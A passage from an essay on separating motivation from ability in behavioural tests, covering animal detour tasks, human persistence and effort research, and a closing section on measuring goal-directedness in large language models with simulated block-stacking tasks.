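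2. When the animal has done this without touching the outside in four out of five trials in a row, the experimenter switches to a transparent cylinder of the same size.
3. The animal gets ten trials with the transparent cylinder. If it touches the outside before it gets the food, it fails the trial.

An animal that fails a trial can still go round to the end and eat the food. The score measures the animal's first move, so an animal can score zero while reaching its goal every time.

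In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published results from 567 animals of 36 species on this task and one other. Absolute brain size predicted performance best, and the great apes scored highest. In the cylinder task, chimpanzees succeeded in every trial, bonobos in 95 per cent and dogs in 79 per cent.

Only seven of the species were birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) repeated the cylinder task with three bird species. The 5 ravens scored 100 per cent, the 10 jackdaws 97 per cent and the 10 New Caledonian crows 92 per cent. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times the size of a raven's, so brain size can't be a good guide to performance on this task across such different animals.

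Parrots have brains at least as large as those of crows, and they are good at turning down a small reward now for a better one later, but the 38 parrots in the 2017 study succeeded in only 45 per cent of trials. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, had already disputed MacLean's conclusions about how self-control evolved. Kabadayi's group agrees with Beran that the cylinder task measures something narrower than self-control, the ability to stop a movement.

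Some of the parrots' failures may not have been failures of inhibition. Any touch of the cylinder counted as a failure, even at the end farthest from the food. When Kabadayi and colleagues counted only touches on the third of the cylinder that held the food, the average score rose to 57 per cent. Great green macaws improved from 59 to 77 per cent, while African grey parrots' scores hardly changed. So the macaws had often been exploring the cylinder or bumping into it by accident.

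MacLean's other task has a similar problem. In the *A-not-B task*, an animal repeatedly finds food under one container, then watches the experimenter move it to another. If the animal doesn't look in the new place, it fails, supposedly because it can't suppress its old habit. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reports that monkeys and apes were the only group in MacLean's data to do better than chance. However, Kabadayi and colleagues point out that each animal had only one trial, and that looking under a third container, which had never held food, also counted as a failure. They also cite an experiment where New Caledonian crows did better after learning to follow a person's hand movements, so untrained crows may have failed because they lost track of the food.

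### Pheasants that had never seen clear plastic

An animal that doesn't know clear plastic is solid has no reason to avoid reaching straight for the food behind it. When Kabadayi and colleagues examined MacLean's results trial by trial, they found that four of the seven bird species improved over the ten trials, which suggests that these birds were learning about the cylinder. The ravens, crows and jackdaws in Kabadayi's own study had lived with transparent objects since they were young.

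For *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised pheasants from the egg to control what the birds knew. The 81 birds that completed every test each faced two obstacles, a cylinder with a mealworm inside and a barrier with a mealworm behind it. Some birds had the cylinder first and others the barrier. For each obstacle, they practised on an opaque version and then had three trials with a transparent one, and the researchers counted their pecks at the plastic.

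Birds that had already dealt with one transparent obstacle pecked less at the other, even on their first attempt. They were also about three days older by then, but that seems too short a time to explain the improvement. Birds' pecks at the two obstacles were only weakly correlated (0.12), which is a poor result for two tasks that are supposed to measure the same ability.

The researchers also tested the pheasants' persistence by fixing a clear lid over about 70 mealworms and counting how often each bird pecked at it in one minute. The birds averaged 50 pecks in the morning and 14 in the afternoon. Those that pecked more at the lid also pecked more at the transparent obstacles, so the more persistent birds appeared to have less inhibitory control. But they took no longer than the others to get the mealworm in the obstacle task, so they would not have appeared to have less control if the researchers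 had measured time instead of pecks.

Van Horik and colleagues suggest that birds with a strong appetite may have found it harder to hold back from food they could see. But they argue that appetite differences probably don't explain their results, because a bird's pecks were unrelated to its sex, its body condition or how quickly it took a free mealworm beside the obstacle. The evidence from the mealworm and body condition is weak, because the birds differed little in how quickly they took the worm, and the researchers measured body condition only after testing ended.

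It is also unclear what pecking at the lid measures. In *Unpacking response Inhibition in animals*, Troisi, Vernouillet and colleagues (2026) gave young gulls almost the same test, with a bowl of fish under a clear cover. But they treat long pecking as a failure of inhibition, since the best thing a gull can do is stop. A bird that keeps pecking at food it can't reach may want the food badly, or it may be bad at stopping. If it is bad at stopping, it should do poorly at the transparent obstacles for the same reason, and the pheasant result is not evidence about desire.

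Among the 87 gulls that completed all the tasks, time spent pecking at the bowl was unrelated to time spent pecking at a transparent barrier (a correlation of 0.03). Troisi and colleagues report that a study of junglefowl didn't find a link between the two either. Both the gulls and the junglefowl had plenty of experience with transparent objects, so the link may appear only in animals unfamiliar with them. The piece of fish placed on top of the cover to get the gulls started may also have encouraged some of them to keep pecking.

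### Can an animal want food too much to reach it?

The pheasant and gull studies only compared individuals. Testing whether motivation causes failure requires changing an animal's motivation. In the closest experiment of this kind, which van Horik and colleagues cite, experimenters raised dogs' arousal by eagerly encouraging them during a detour task. Assistance dogs, which were calm to begin with, did better, but pet dogs, which started out more excited, did worse. Arousal isn't the same as wanting the food, since a dog may get excited about the person. But the experiment shows that raising arousal can help or hurt, depending on how aroused the animal already is.

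A simple model shows how this could happen. Troisi and colleagues describe inhibition as a race between a process that starts an action and one that stops it. Suppose that seeing the food triggers a direct reach at an average rate *g*, that the barrier triggers stopping at an average rate *s*, and that both take a random, exponentially distributed time. The animal holds back if the stopping process finishes first, which has probability

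*s* / (*s* + *g*)

If *s* is 2 and *g* is 1, the animal holds back in 67 per cent of trials. If more attractive food raises *g* to 4, it holds back in only 33 per cent. An animal with *g* at 1 and *s* at 0.5 also holds back in 33 per cent. The same low rate can therefore come from a strong desire or a weak ability to stop.

When a reward is visible, wanting it more can help or hinder a detour, whereas in the simple model of quitting, a more valuable goal always makes an agent do more work. An animal that hardly wants the food won't approach the plastic barrier. One that wants it moderately will go round, and one that wants it very much may run into the barrier. A tester who takes a failed detour as a sign of weak desire could therefore rank the keenest animal last.

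How often this happens is uncertain. If *g* varied a lot between animals, those that approached food faster should make more errors. But in a later pheasant experiment, the time a bird took to reach a free mealworm didn't predict how often it pecked at the cylinder. Gulls that approached the food quickly in one task also did so in the others (correlations of 0.30 to 0.44), so they seem to differ in something like *g*. However, Troisi and colleagues didn't predict whether the faster gulls would be worse at stopping.

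### Passing the test by habit

That later pheasant experiment was about the opposite mistake, where an animal passes the test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The food is usually in the same place in every trial, so an animal might learn a movement, such as "go left", and repeat it without having to resist anything.

Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, tested 62 pheasants on a transparent cylinder, gave them ten training trials with a transparent barrier, and then tested them on the cylinder again. For 37 of the birds the barrier stayed on one side of the chamber, so the same movement always worked. For the other 25 it switched sides from trial to trial. In the final test, the birds trained with the fixed barrier pecked at the cylinder about 58 per cent less than before training,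 while those trained with the switching barrier pecked about 4 per cent more.

Both groups had practised holding back, but only the group that could repeat one movement improved. That fits the idea of a learned routine, but two other results don't. When the researchers removed the barrier after training and left its posts standing, 70 per cent of the first group and 92 per cent of the second went straight through the gap, although a bird following a routine should have walked around it. The birds that did walk around it improved no more on the cylinder than the others.

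The groups also differed on the first training trial, before any barrier had moved, so the second group may have contained more determined peckers by chance. And since there was no untrained group, we can't tell whether the fixed barrier helped or the moving one did harm. The experiment shows that training can change the score a great deal in a few days, but it is weaker evidence about why.

### Great tits at their own nests

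If detour scores depended mainly on appetite and experience, an animal's score should change when they do. Davidson, Reichert and colleagues tested this with wild great tits in Ireland in *Inhibitory control performance is repeatable over time and across contexts* (2022). They fixed a flexible barrier in front of each nestbox entrance, so that parents bringing food to their chicks had to fly under it. The barrier was opaque at first and then transparent. In the first year, 7 birds hit or touched the opaque barrier a total of 8 times, while 36 of the 43 birds hit or touched the transparent one a total of 130 times.

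This design avoids some of the problems in the pheasant studies. The reward was access to the nest, so a bird's own hunger should have mattered less. Davidson and colleagues also scored only a bird's first action on each approach, so a persistent bird couldn't lower its score by pecking repeatedly.

They tested 76 birds at the nest over two springs, and 35 in captivity with the usual cylinder and pieces of wax worm. None of the suspected confounds significantly predicted a bird's score. At the nest, these included the number of chicks, the laying date, wing length and the amount of training. In captivity, they included how long the bird took to complete its ten trials and how much it explored a new room.

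Scores were also repeatable. *Repeatability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was 0.19 between years and 0.18 between the nest and captivity, both statistically significant. About four fifths of the variation therefore came from something else, and the estimates depend on only 8 birds tested in both years and 10 tested in both settings.

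Repeatability alone doesn't show that a test measures ability, because an animal may be keen every time. Davidson and colleagues cite a study in which great tits' problem-solving was repeatable largely because of motivation. Their own comparison is harder to explain by motivation, because feeding chicks in spring is such a different incentive from eating a worm in a winter aviary. They accept that the birds' motivation may have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

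Results from other wild birds vary. One study of New Zealand robins found almost no repeatability in detour scores (0.002), and birds in poor condition did worse. But *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* cites later work on the same species that found scores were repeatable over the long term and resistant to several confounds. Australian magpies' scores had a repeatability of 0.80, though the tests were only two weeks apart. Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the detour task but check it for confounds in each species and set-up.

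The apparatus can matter as much as the species. Captive great tits succeeded in only 41 per cent of trials in the study by Davidson and colleagues, while Isaksson, Utku Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, found that great tits did about as well as apes. Davidson and colleagues chose the size of their cylinder to make the task neither too easy nor too hard. That is sensible for comparing great tits with one another, but it means the score can't be used to compare them with apes.

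### Finding out why an animal failed

A tester can rule out several explanations by changing one part of the task at a time. The table shows what to expect if an animal has only one problem.

| Reason for failing | Free food nearby | Opaque barrier | Clear barrier, after experience with clear plastic | Clear barrier, better food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want the food | Ignores it | Doesn't try | Doesn't try | May start to succeed |
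| Can't find or follow the route | Eats it | Fails | Fails | Still fails |
| Doesn't know clear plastic is solid | Eats it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Still fails at first |
| Can't hold back from visible food | Eats it | Succeeds | Fails | Fails more often |

The opaque barrier is the most useful of these controls. It requires the same route and movements as the transparent one, for the same reward, so an animal that gets round it must be able to make the detour and want the food enough to do so. *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task* (2026) gives much the same reason for training animals on an opaque barrier first. In the 2019 experiment, pheasants averaged 0.6 pecks on their last trial with the opaque cylinder and 31 on their first with the transparent one, so something about the clear plastic caused the errors.

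Training also ensures that the animal knows a route, but it may teach a routine. To avoid this, *High temperatures are associated with reduced cognitive performance* (2023) left out the opaque stage when testing wild babblers. The birds could get the mealworm on their first trial even if they pecked the barrier, so all of them had a chance to discover that it was there. Their score was the number of trials they needed to get six right in a row, with a limit of 120. But a score that depends on so many trials must partly measure how fast the birds learn.

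Free food is a good check that an animal is hungry and not afraid of the apparatus, but like the rats' maze without a barrier, it reveals little about how much the animal wants the food. Some researchers also exclude animals that don't take part. Troisi and colleagues excluded gulls that never touched the apparatus or ate the food, to compare only birds with some motivation. In the 2019 pheasant study, van Horik and colleagues analysed only the 62 birds, of the 126 they had hatched, that got the mealworm in every trial. They left out birds that pecked but never got the worm, because those birds might not have known how to reach it. That makes sense in a study of inhibition, but in a study of goals it would exclude the very animals that want the food and can't get it.

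For the last column of the table, the tester first needs to know which food the animal prefers. Salamone's group checked this in rats by giving them free access to both foods. A tester could do the same and then put each food behind the clear barrier. If the animal does better with its favourite, it was probably failing for lack of interest. If it does worse, the sight of the food is probably making the detour harder. The pheasant and gull experiments used the same food throughout, so they don't show which of these happens.

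Even with all four controls, a tester can't distinguish a strong pull towards the food from a weak ability to stop, because both produce the results in the last row of the table. In the race model, the odds of holding back are *s*/*g*, and a better food reduces those odds by the same factor in either case. A tester who only wants to know whether the animal has the goal doesn't need to distinguish them, because the animal wants the food either way. Recording what the animal does after its first mistake also helps. Most of the gulls touched the transparent barrier, but only 6 of the 99 that took part in that task failed to get round it within three minutes.

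## How much of persistence is belief about the chance of success?

An animal that can get around a barrier may still not try if it doesn't expect to succeed. In the simple model of quitting, an agent gives up after *pV*/κ units of work, so halving its probability of success, *p*, shortens its persistence as much as halving the value of the goal, *V*. Experimenters who work with animals usually try to keep *p* near 1, for example by using a lever that always delivers a reward. Psychologists who work with people can also tell them the odds or ask them to estimate them.

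### Puzzles that nobody could solve

In an *expectancy-value theory*, motivation is the product of how likely a person thinks success is and how much they would value it. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, added that people take more pride in succeeding at something hard. If *P* is the chance of success as the person judges it, he set the value of succeeding at 1 − *P*, which gives

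motivation to achieve = *M* × *P* × (1 − *P*)

Here *M* is the person's achievement motive, a lasting disposition to enjoy accomplishing things. If *M* is 1, motivation is 0.09 when the chance of success is 90 per cent, 0.25 when it is 50 per cent, and 0.09 when it is 10 per cent.

In the simple model, better odds always make an agent persist longer. In Atkinson's model, better odds also make success less valuable, so failure can increase motivation. Someone who thinks they have an 80 per cent chance of solving a puzzle starts with a motivation of 0.16. If a few failures lower their estimate to 70 per cent, their motivation rises to 0.21, and it keeps rising with further failures until their estimate reaches 50 per cent. Someone who starts with an estimate of 5 per cent loses motivation from the first failure.

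Atkinson also allowed for fear of failure, assuming that failure is most embarrassing when the task looks easy. If *F* is the strength of this fear, the total becomes (*M* − *F*) × *P* × (1 − *P*). For a person with more fear than ambition, the total is negative for every task, so they will work only if they have another reason to, such as social pressure. They should be most reluctant at even odds. Failing at a supposedly easy puzzle should therefore make them want to leave, while repeatedly failing at one that almost nobody solves should make them less reluctant to continue.

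Norman Feather tested these predictions in 1961, in an experiment that Chubb describes in *Construct Validation of the Motive for Success*. Feather gave 89 male undergraduates a line-tracing puzzle that had no solution, and told them it measured important abilities. He told half of them that 70 per cent of people solved it and the other half that 5 per cent did. After each failure, a man could take another copy of the same puzzle or move on to a different one. Feather measured achievement motive from stories the men wrote about pictures, and fear of failure from a questionnaire about test anxiety. He then compared the men who scored above the median on achievement motive and below it on fear of failure with the men who scored the other way round.

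The combination of motive and stated odds had a significant effect on persistence, but neither did by itself. As *Thoughts and Actions Associated with Achievement Motivation* (Weiner, 1969) summarizes the results, ambitious men persisted longer when they thought the puzzle was easy, and anxious men when they thought it was hard. A tester who used only the "easy" version would have concluded that the ambitious men cared more about solving puzzles, and one who used only the "hard" version would have concluded that the anxious men did.

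The evidence is fairly weak. Feather's test statistic was 7.89, just above the 7.81 needed for significance, and his groups were small because he left out men who were high or low on both measures. In a second experiment, *Persistence at a difficult task with alternative task of intermediate difficulty* (1963), Feather told 60 men that an insoluble puzzle was very hard and let them switch to one of medium difficulty. The ambitious men persisted longer if they rated their chances higher at the start, but ratings and persistence were unrelated among the anxious men. The men's ratings also tended to rise during the first few failures before they fell, so a tester can't assume that every failure lowers *p*.

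Atkinson found some support for the peak at even odds in an experiment where women competed for small cash prizes and did best at intermediate odds. Later researchers have repeatedly failed to replicate that result. But if people value success partly because it is unlikely, a tester who changes the odds also changes the value of the goal, wherever the peak is.

### Trying as hard as the task needs

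The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a different relation between difficulty and effort in his *motivational intensity theory*. Gendolla, Wright and Richter (2019) explain in *Advancing Issues in Motivation Intensity Research* that the theory assumes people avoid wasting effort. People put in what a task seems to need, so they try harder at harder tasks. Once a task needs more effort than the goal justifies, or looks impossible, they stop trying. Gendolla and his co-authors give the example of someone who is able to lift a weight and willing to do it for $10. Offering them $30 shouldn't make them lift any harder, because the weight is the same.

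Suppose a task of difficulty *d* takes *d*/*a* units of effort from a person with ability *a*. The table shows the effort that three people would make, two with an ability of 2 and one with an ability of 1. Two of the three are keen and will spend up to 8 units of effort on the goal, while the other is lukewarm and will spend up to 4.

| Difficulty | Able and keen | Able and lukewarm | Less able and keen |
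|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the two easier tasks, the able people try equally hard, although one wants the goal twice as much. Their effort shows only that the goal is worth at least that much effort to them. The less able person tries harder than either because the same task requires more effort from someone with less ability. At a difficulty of 12, the less able person gives up, and so does the able person who wants the goal less. A tester who saw only that task would think neither of them cared. An able person who believed they lacked ability would act the same way as the less able person.

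Most tests of the theory measure effort through the heart and blood vessels. One measure is the *pre-ejection period*, the time between the electrical signal for a heartbeat and the opening of the valve that lets blood out of the heart. It lasts about a tenth of a second at rest and shortens when the nervous system prepares the body for action. Many studies instead use systolic blood pressure, which is easier to measure but also depends on how constricted the blood vessels are.

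In a 2002 experiment described by Gendolla and colleagues, Eubanks, Wright and Williams offered people either $10 or $100 for success at a memory task. Heart rate rose steadily from the very easy version to the very difficult one when the prize was $100, but when it was $10, heart rate rose at first and then dropped on the two hardest versions. The larger prize made no difference on the easier versions. The theory predicts this pattern, although the result was clearest in heart rate, which can rise for reasons unrelated to effort.

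In a 2003 experiment by Wright, Martin and Bland, people did an easy or a tiring counting task and then worked on arithmetic problems for a prize. The tired people's blood pressure rose more than the others' when the standard for winning was low, and less when the standard was high. Tired people could therefore look more or less motivated than rested people, depending on the standard.

Richter, Gendolla and Wright (2016) report in *Three Decades of Research on Motivational Intensity Theory* that most studies support the theory, but some findings don't fit. The clearest exceptions come from studies in which people squeeze a handle. Stanek and Richter (2016) used this task in *Evidence Against the Primacy of Energy Conservation* because the force of a squeeze roughly indicates the energy a person spends and can be compared with the force the task required.

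In their third experiment, 20 students could earn about five cents each time they squeezed hard enough to reach a target force. Three of the four targets were possible, but the fourth, 500 newtons, was out of reach. The students had 80 trials to learn this before the researchers began the measurements below, and they knew they could choose not to squeeze.

| Force required (newtons) | Average peak force (newtons) | Excess |
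|---|---|---|
| 50 | 138 | 88 |
| 100 | 157 | 57 |
| 150 | 178 | 28 |
| 500 | 69 | – |

Force rose as the task got harder and fell when it became impossible, as the theory predicts. But the students squeezed much harder than they needed to, and only 4 of the 20 more or less stopped squeezing for the impossible target. In the second experiment, where each person had a single target throughout, nobody given the impossible target gave up, even after 40 failures in a row.

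Some of the excess may be a safety margin, since a squeeze that falls just short earns nothing, while one that is too strong takes only a little extra effort. But stronger squeezes are usually harder to control, so this doesn't explain why the margin was largest for the weakest target. Perhaps squeezing took too little effort for the students to bother saving any. They may also have wanted to please the experimenters, or enjoyed squeezing, in which case their persistence was real but had a goal other than the money.

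Stanek and Richter then looked at 40 earlier studies that had predicted people would give up completely under certain conditions. In those conditions, average blood pressure stayed clearly above its resting level. Some people may not have realized that the task was hopeless, and an average above resting level doesn't show that everyone kept trying. But a tester can't assume that an agent stops as soon as success becomes impossible, or that any effort it makes on an impossible task comes from a strong desire.

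### Waiting without knowing how long

Waiting for a reward takes little ability or effort, but how long someone waits can still depend on when they expect the reward as well as how much they want it. A person who doesn't know when it will come has to keep revising their estimate of the time left. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable pointed out that the time already spent waiting can be evidence that the remaining wait will be shorter or longer than the person had thought, depending on how the delays vary.

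Compare two situations in which the average delay is 10 seconds. In one, every delay between 0 and 20 seconds is equally likely. After *t* seconds, the expected remaining wait is (20 − *t*)/2, which gets shorter all the time. In the other, most delays are short but a few are very long, and the chance of still waiting after *t* seconds is

(1 + *t*/10)^(−2)

After *t* seconds of waiting, the expected remaining wait is then 10 + *t* seconds. It rises from 10 seconds at the start to 30 seconds after a 20-second wait, because a delay that has already lasted that long is probably a long one.

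Suppose a person can abandon a wait at any time and start a new one after a 2-second pause. They earn the most from the evenly spread delays by always waiting to the end. When the delays are long-tailed, it is best to quit after about 8.6 seconds, which earns 29 per cent more than always waiting. The size of the reward doesn't change the best strategy in either case, as in the marginal value theorem.

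In experiments published in 2012, McGuire and Kable tested whether people learn from experience how long to wait for a reward. Participants waited for small cash rewards and could give up on any wait to move on to the next. The researchers didn't tell them how the delays varied. People whose delays were evenly spread learned to wait, and those whose delays had a long tail learned to quit sooner. Since the rewards were the same, the difference in persistence must have come largely from what people had learned to expect.

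Other researchers have used versions of this task. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, a token on a screen started out worth nothing, then changed colour after a random delay and became worth 10 cents. People could sell it early to get a new one. *Multiple Facets of Value-Based Decision Making in Major Depressive Disorder* describes a version with two seven-minute blocks. People earned most in the first block by always waiting for 30 cents, and in the second by giving up after a while and taking 2 cents.

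People don't adjust perfectly. In *When to quit*, the best policy was to give up after 3 seconds. Among 2,420 decisions to quit after some waiting, the median came at 4.5 seconds, and 60 per cent came too late. These figures exclude trials on which people quit immediately, so they may exaggerate how patient people were overall. A person who waits too long may want the money badly, or may not yet have learned how bad the long waits are.

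Persistence also depends on the alternatives. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017) tested 50 people who had been fasting. They quit sooner in blocks where money was available at a higher rate, because each second of waiting then meant giving up more money. They also quit sooner after a drink that contained calories, even though they were waiting for money.

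McGuire and Kable applied their argument to the best-known test of patience, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting until an adult comes back. The child usually doesn't know how long that will take. If the adult has been gone for ten minutes, the child may reasonably conclude that the wait will be long and eat the marshmallow after all.

A child may also doubt that the second marshmallow exists. Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin tested this in 2013 with 28 children aged between three and five. An adult gave each child some poor art supplies and promised better ones if the child waited. The adult then brought the better supplies to half of the children and returned to the other half with only an apology. The adult did the same with stickers before giving the children the marshmallow test. Children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes on average,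 and 9 of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Children with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes on average, and only one of the 14 lasted the full time.

Two broken promises thus cut the waiting time by three quarters, a very large effect for such a brief experience. The disappointed children may also have been upset, or less willing to do what the adult wanted. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* helps to rule out disappointment as the whole explanation. Preschoolers waited an average of 734 seconds in a baseline condition, 535 seconds when an adult had broken commitments and the outcome was bad, and 394 seconds when the adult had broken them but the outcome was good. Children who got a good outcome should have avoided most of the disappointment, yet they still waited less than the baseline group. They might still have liked the adult less, which could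 also have shortened their wait.

### Why occasional rewards make animals persist

An animal's past rewards also affect how long it persists. When food stops coming, a rat that used to receive it for only some of its lever presses usually goes on pressing for longer than a rat that received it for every press. Psychologists call this the *partial-reinforcement extinction effect*. Anyone who took persistence as a sign of desire, or resistance to change as a measure of a response's strength, would say that the rat with fewer rewards had come to want the food more.

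A simpler explanation is that the second rat takes longer to notice the change. Suppose a lever has given one rat food on nine presses in ten and another on one press in four, at random. When the food stops, each rat thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the lever no longer works. If the lever still worked, the first rat would have only a 1 per cent chance of two misses in a row. After two misses, by Bayes' rule, it should think the lever is more likely broken than not. The second rat is used to misses, so it should take 16 to reach the same conclusion. If both rats quit at that point, the second persists eight times as long as the first, though they may be equally hungry.

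This matters for obstacle tests because blocking a path that used to work is much like stopping the food. An animal that has always got through on the first try has good reason to give up sooner than one that has often had to try again.

The explanation does not easily account for two experiments from 1962, by H. M. Jenkins with pigeons and John Theios with rats. Some of the animals were rewarded only occasionally at first, then for every response over a long spell. When the rewards stopped, the change should have been as obvious to these animals as to those rewarded every time from the start, yet they kept responding for longer. One could reply that an animal that has been through unrewarded spells has reason to expect this one to end too, but then its persistence depends on a belief about what rewards usually do, as well as on whether it notices the change.

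Abram Amsel proposed that missing an expected reward frustrates an animal, and that if it keeps going while frustrated and then gets food, frustration becomes a cue to keep going. E. J. Capaldi proposed instead that a rat remembers the last trial went unrewarded, and has learned that food often follows such trials. Consistent with Capaldi's account, rats persist longer after training with longer runs of unrewarded trials before each reward. However, giving rats a sedative during training weakens the effect, which fits Amsel's account better. Both accounts may be partly right.

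Charles Gallistel and John Gibbon suggested in 2000 that animals quit after missing a certain number of expected rewards, however many responses that takes. A rat used to one reward in four presses would then make four times as many presses before quitting as a rat used to one per press, but both would miss the same number of rewards. A tester could correct for this by counting missed rewards instead of presses, though how well that works depends on how accurate the theory is. In the Bayesian example, the two rats miss 1.8 and 4 expected rewards before they quit, so counting missed rewards would remove most of the difference but not all.

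### Measuring or fixing the odds

The obvious way to measure people's beliefs about their chance of success is to ask them. In *Effects of prior success and failure on expectations of success*, Feather had people rate their chances before each of 15 anagrams, and arranged for half the people to fail the first five and the other half to solve them. Asking before every attempt, rather than only at the start, shows how the estimates change. But a person's rating may depend on how much they want to succeed. Atkinson suspected that ambitious people overestimate their chances, because in his experiments they were most motivated when the stated odds were about one in three rather than one in two. If he was right, dividing a person's persistence by their own estimate of *p* would remove some of the effect of wanting to succeed.

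The tester could instead tell people the odds, as Feather did in 1961. They may not believe the figure, or may think that it doesn't apply to them. A lottery is more convincing, since people know that they can't influence it. The button-pressing task used in depression research works this way, but a lottery fixes only part of *p*, which is really a product:

*p* = chance of completing the task × chance that completing it pays

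If someone thinks they have a 40 per cent chance of finishing a task, and finishing brings an 88 per cent chance of being paid, they will see their overall chance of being paid as 35 per cent. To hold both probabilities constant, researchers must use a task that everyone is sure they can finish.

Animals can't report how likely they think they are to succeed, and they can't be told the odds, so experimenters have to shape their expectations through training. Giving every animal the same number of successes and failures helps, but animals that learn at different speeds can still finish the same training with different expectations. They also bring earlier experience with them, as the children in Kidd's study must have done.

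Motivational intensity theory suggests a less obvious method, hiding how hard the task is. If people don't know how much effort they need, they should put in as much as the goal justifies, so their effort should rise with its value. In an experiment described by Gendolla and colleagues, people memorized strings of letters to win either an attractive poster or an ugly one. When they knew the task was short and easy, their blood pressure rose only a little for either poster. When they didn't know how long it would last, it rose more for the attractive one. Similarly, Mazeres, Brinkmann and Richter report in *Explicit achievement motive strength determines effort-related myocardial beta-adrenergic activity* that people's achievement motives predicted how hard the heart worked when the difficulty was unclear but not when it was clear. *Clarity of task difficulty moderates the impact of the explicit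 achievement motive* extends the idea to physical effort in handgrip tasks.

But hiding a task's difficulty doesn't remove the effect of *p*. Richter and Gendolla put people in a good, neutral or bad mood and then gave them a task of unknown difficulty with a cash prize. The better their mood, the more likely they thought they were to get the money, and the more their blood pressure rose as they worked. The difference in expected success statistically accounted for the difference in blood pressure. A cheerful person can therefore seem to want the prize more than a gloomy one who values it just as highly.

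## Can tests of AI models be corrected for capability?

Anyone testing rats or students has to infer their ability from behaviour that also depends on what they want. The same is true of AI models, but the tester can start a fresh copy of the same model for every trial. One copy can attempt a whole task while others attempt its parts, and none gets tired or full from the others' trials.

In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere used this advantage to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text and can act by writing commands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which proposes a mathematical model of what such systems tend to do, notes that AI evaluation has mostly measured what they can do. Earlier measures of goal-directedness, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, often in effect measured how well a system performed.

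### The share of its ability that an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define *goal-directedness* (GD) as the share of its capability that an agent actually applies to a given goal:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_max − *R*₀)

- *R* is the agent's average return, meaning its score on the task.
- *R*₀ is the average return of a policy that acts at random.
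- *R*_max is the average return the agent would get if it fully used its capabilities.

Suppose the task is to build a tower from two blocks, and the return is the tower's height. Random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the agent's towers average 16.5 cm. If the agent could have averaged 17.5 cm, its GD is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If 16.5 cm was the best it could do, the same towers give it a GD of 1.5/1.5 = 1.

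A score of 0 means the agent did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse. A score above 1 means the tester underestimated the agent's ability.

In the simple model of quitting, agent B gave up early because it lacked ability, and agent D because its cost per unit of work was higher. GD compares an agent with the best that an agent of its ability could do. It is designed to avoid penalizing B, but it still penalizes D, which could have done better. GD therefore corrects for capability but not for cost sensitivity, so a low score may mean either that the agent cares little about the goal or that its cost of effort is high.

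The correction works least well for very weak agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move, so it behaves the same whether or not it wants the cheese. The stone's best return equals its random return, so its GD is 0/0, although Rajcic and Søgaard think that comparing an agent with its own best performance could in theory deal with such cases. For an agent that can barely beat chance, GD is very sensitive to measurement error. If the best it can do is 15.2 cm, an error of 0.1 cm in measuring its towers changes its GD by 0.5, compared with 0.04 for an agent that can reach 17.5 cm.

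### Measuring blocks and simulating towers

The numbers in the example are close to those in the real experiment. Everitt and colleagues gave models a simulated table with three, four or five blocks on it, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the Information Gathering task, a model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It wasn't told the blocks' heights but could measure each block as often as it liked. Each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers told the models that the readings were noisy and that taking several would help.

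To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers gave other copies of it a subtask, Height Estimation, in which the only goal was to work out the height of one block. They recorded the errors in the model's final answers, then estimated *R*_max and *R*₀ by simulation:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the tower task.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's errors in Height Estimation.
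3. Stack the two blocks that now seem tallest and record the tower's true height.
4. Stack two blocks at random and record that height too.

They repeated this 10,000 times. The average height in step 3 is *R*_max, and the average in step 4 is *R*₀. A model that measures badly in the subtask will often pick the wrong blocks in the simulation, so it has a lower standard to meet.

The other three tasks use the same method with more subtasks. In each, the model must divide all the blocks between two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible.

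| Task | What the model must do | Abilities measured in subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Choose the best division, given the heights | Listing possible divisions, calculating tower heights, picking the best division from a list |
| Plan and Execute | Choose the best division and build it | The three above, plus building a specified pair of towers |
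| Combined | Measure the blocks, then choose and build the best division | All five |

The last two tasks also include setbacks. Each action has a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

### What the models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: three versions of Google's Gemini, three of OpenAI's GPT and two of Anthropic's Claude. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with each number of blocks. They left out runs still unfinished after about 100 steps, mainly from the smaller models, and dropped a model from any task it failed to understand. As with the pheasants that never got the mealworm, these exclusions remove some of the cases where lack of ability and lack of effort are hardest to tell apart.

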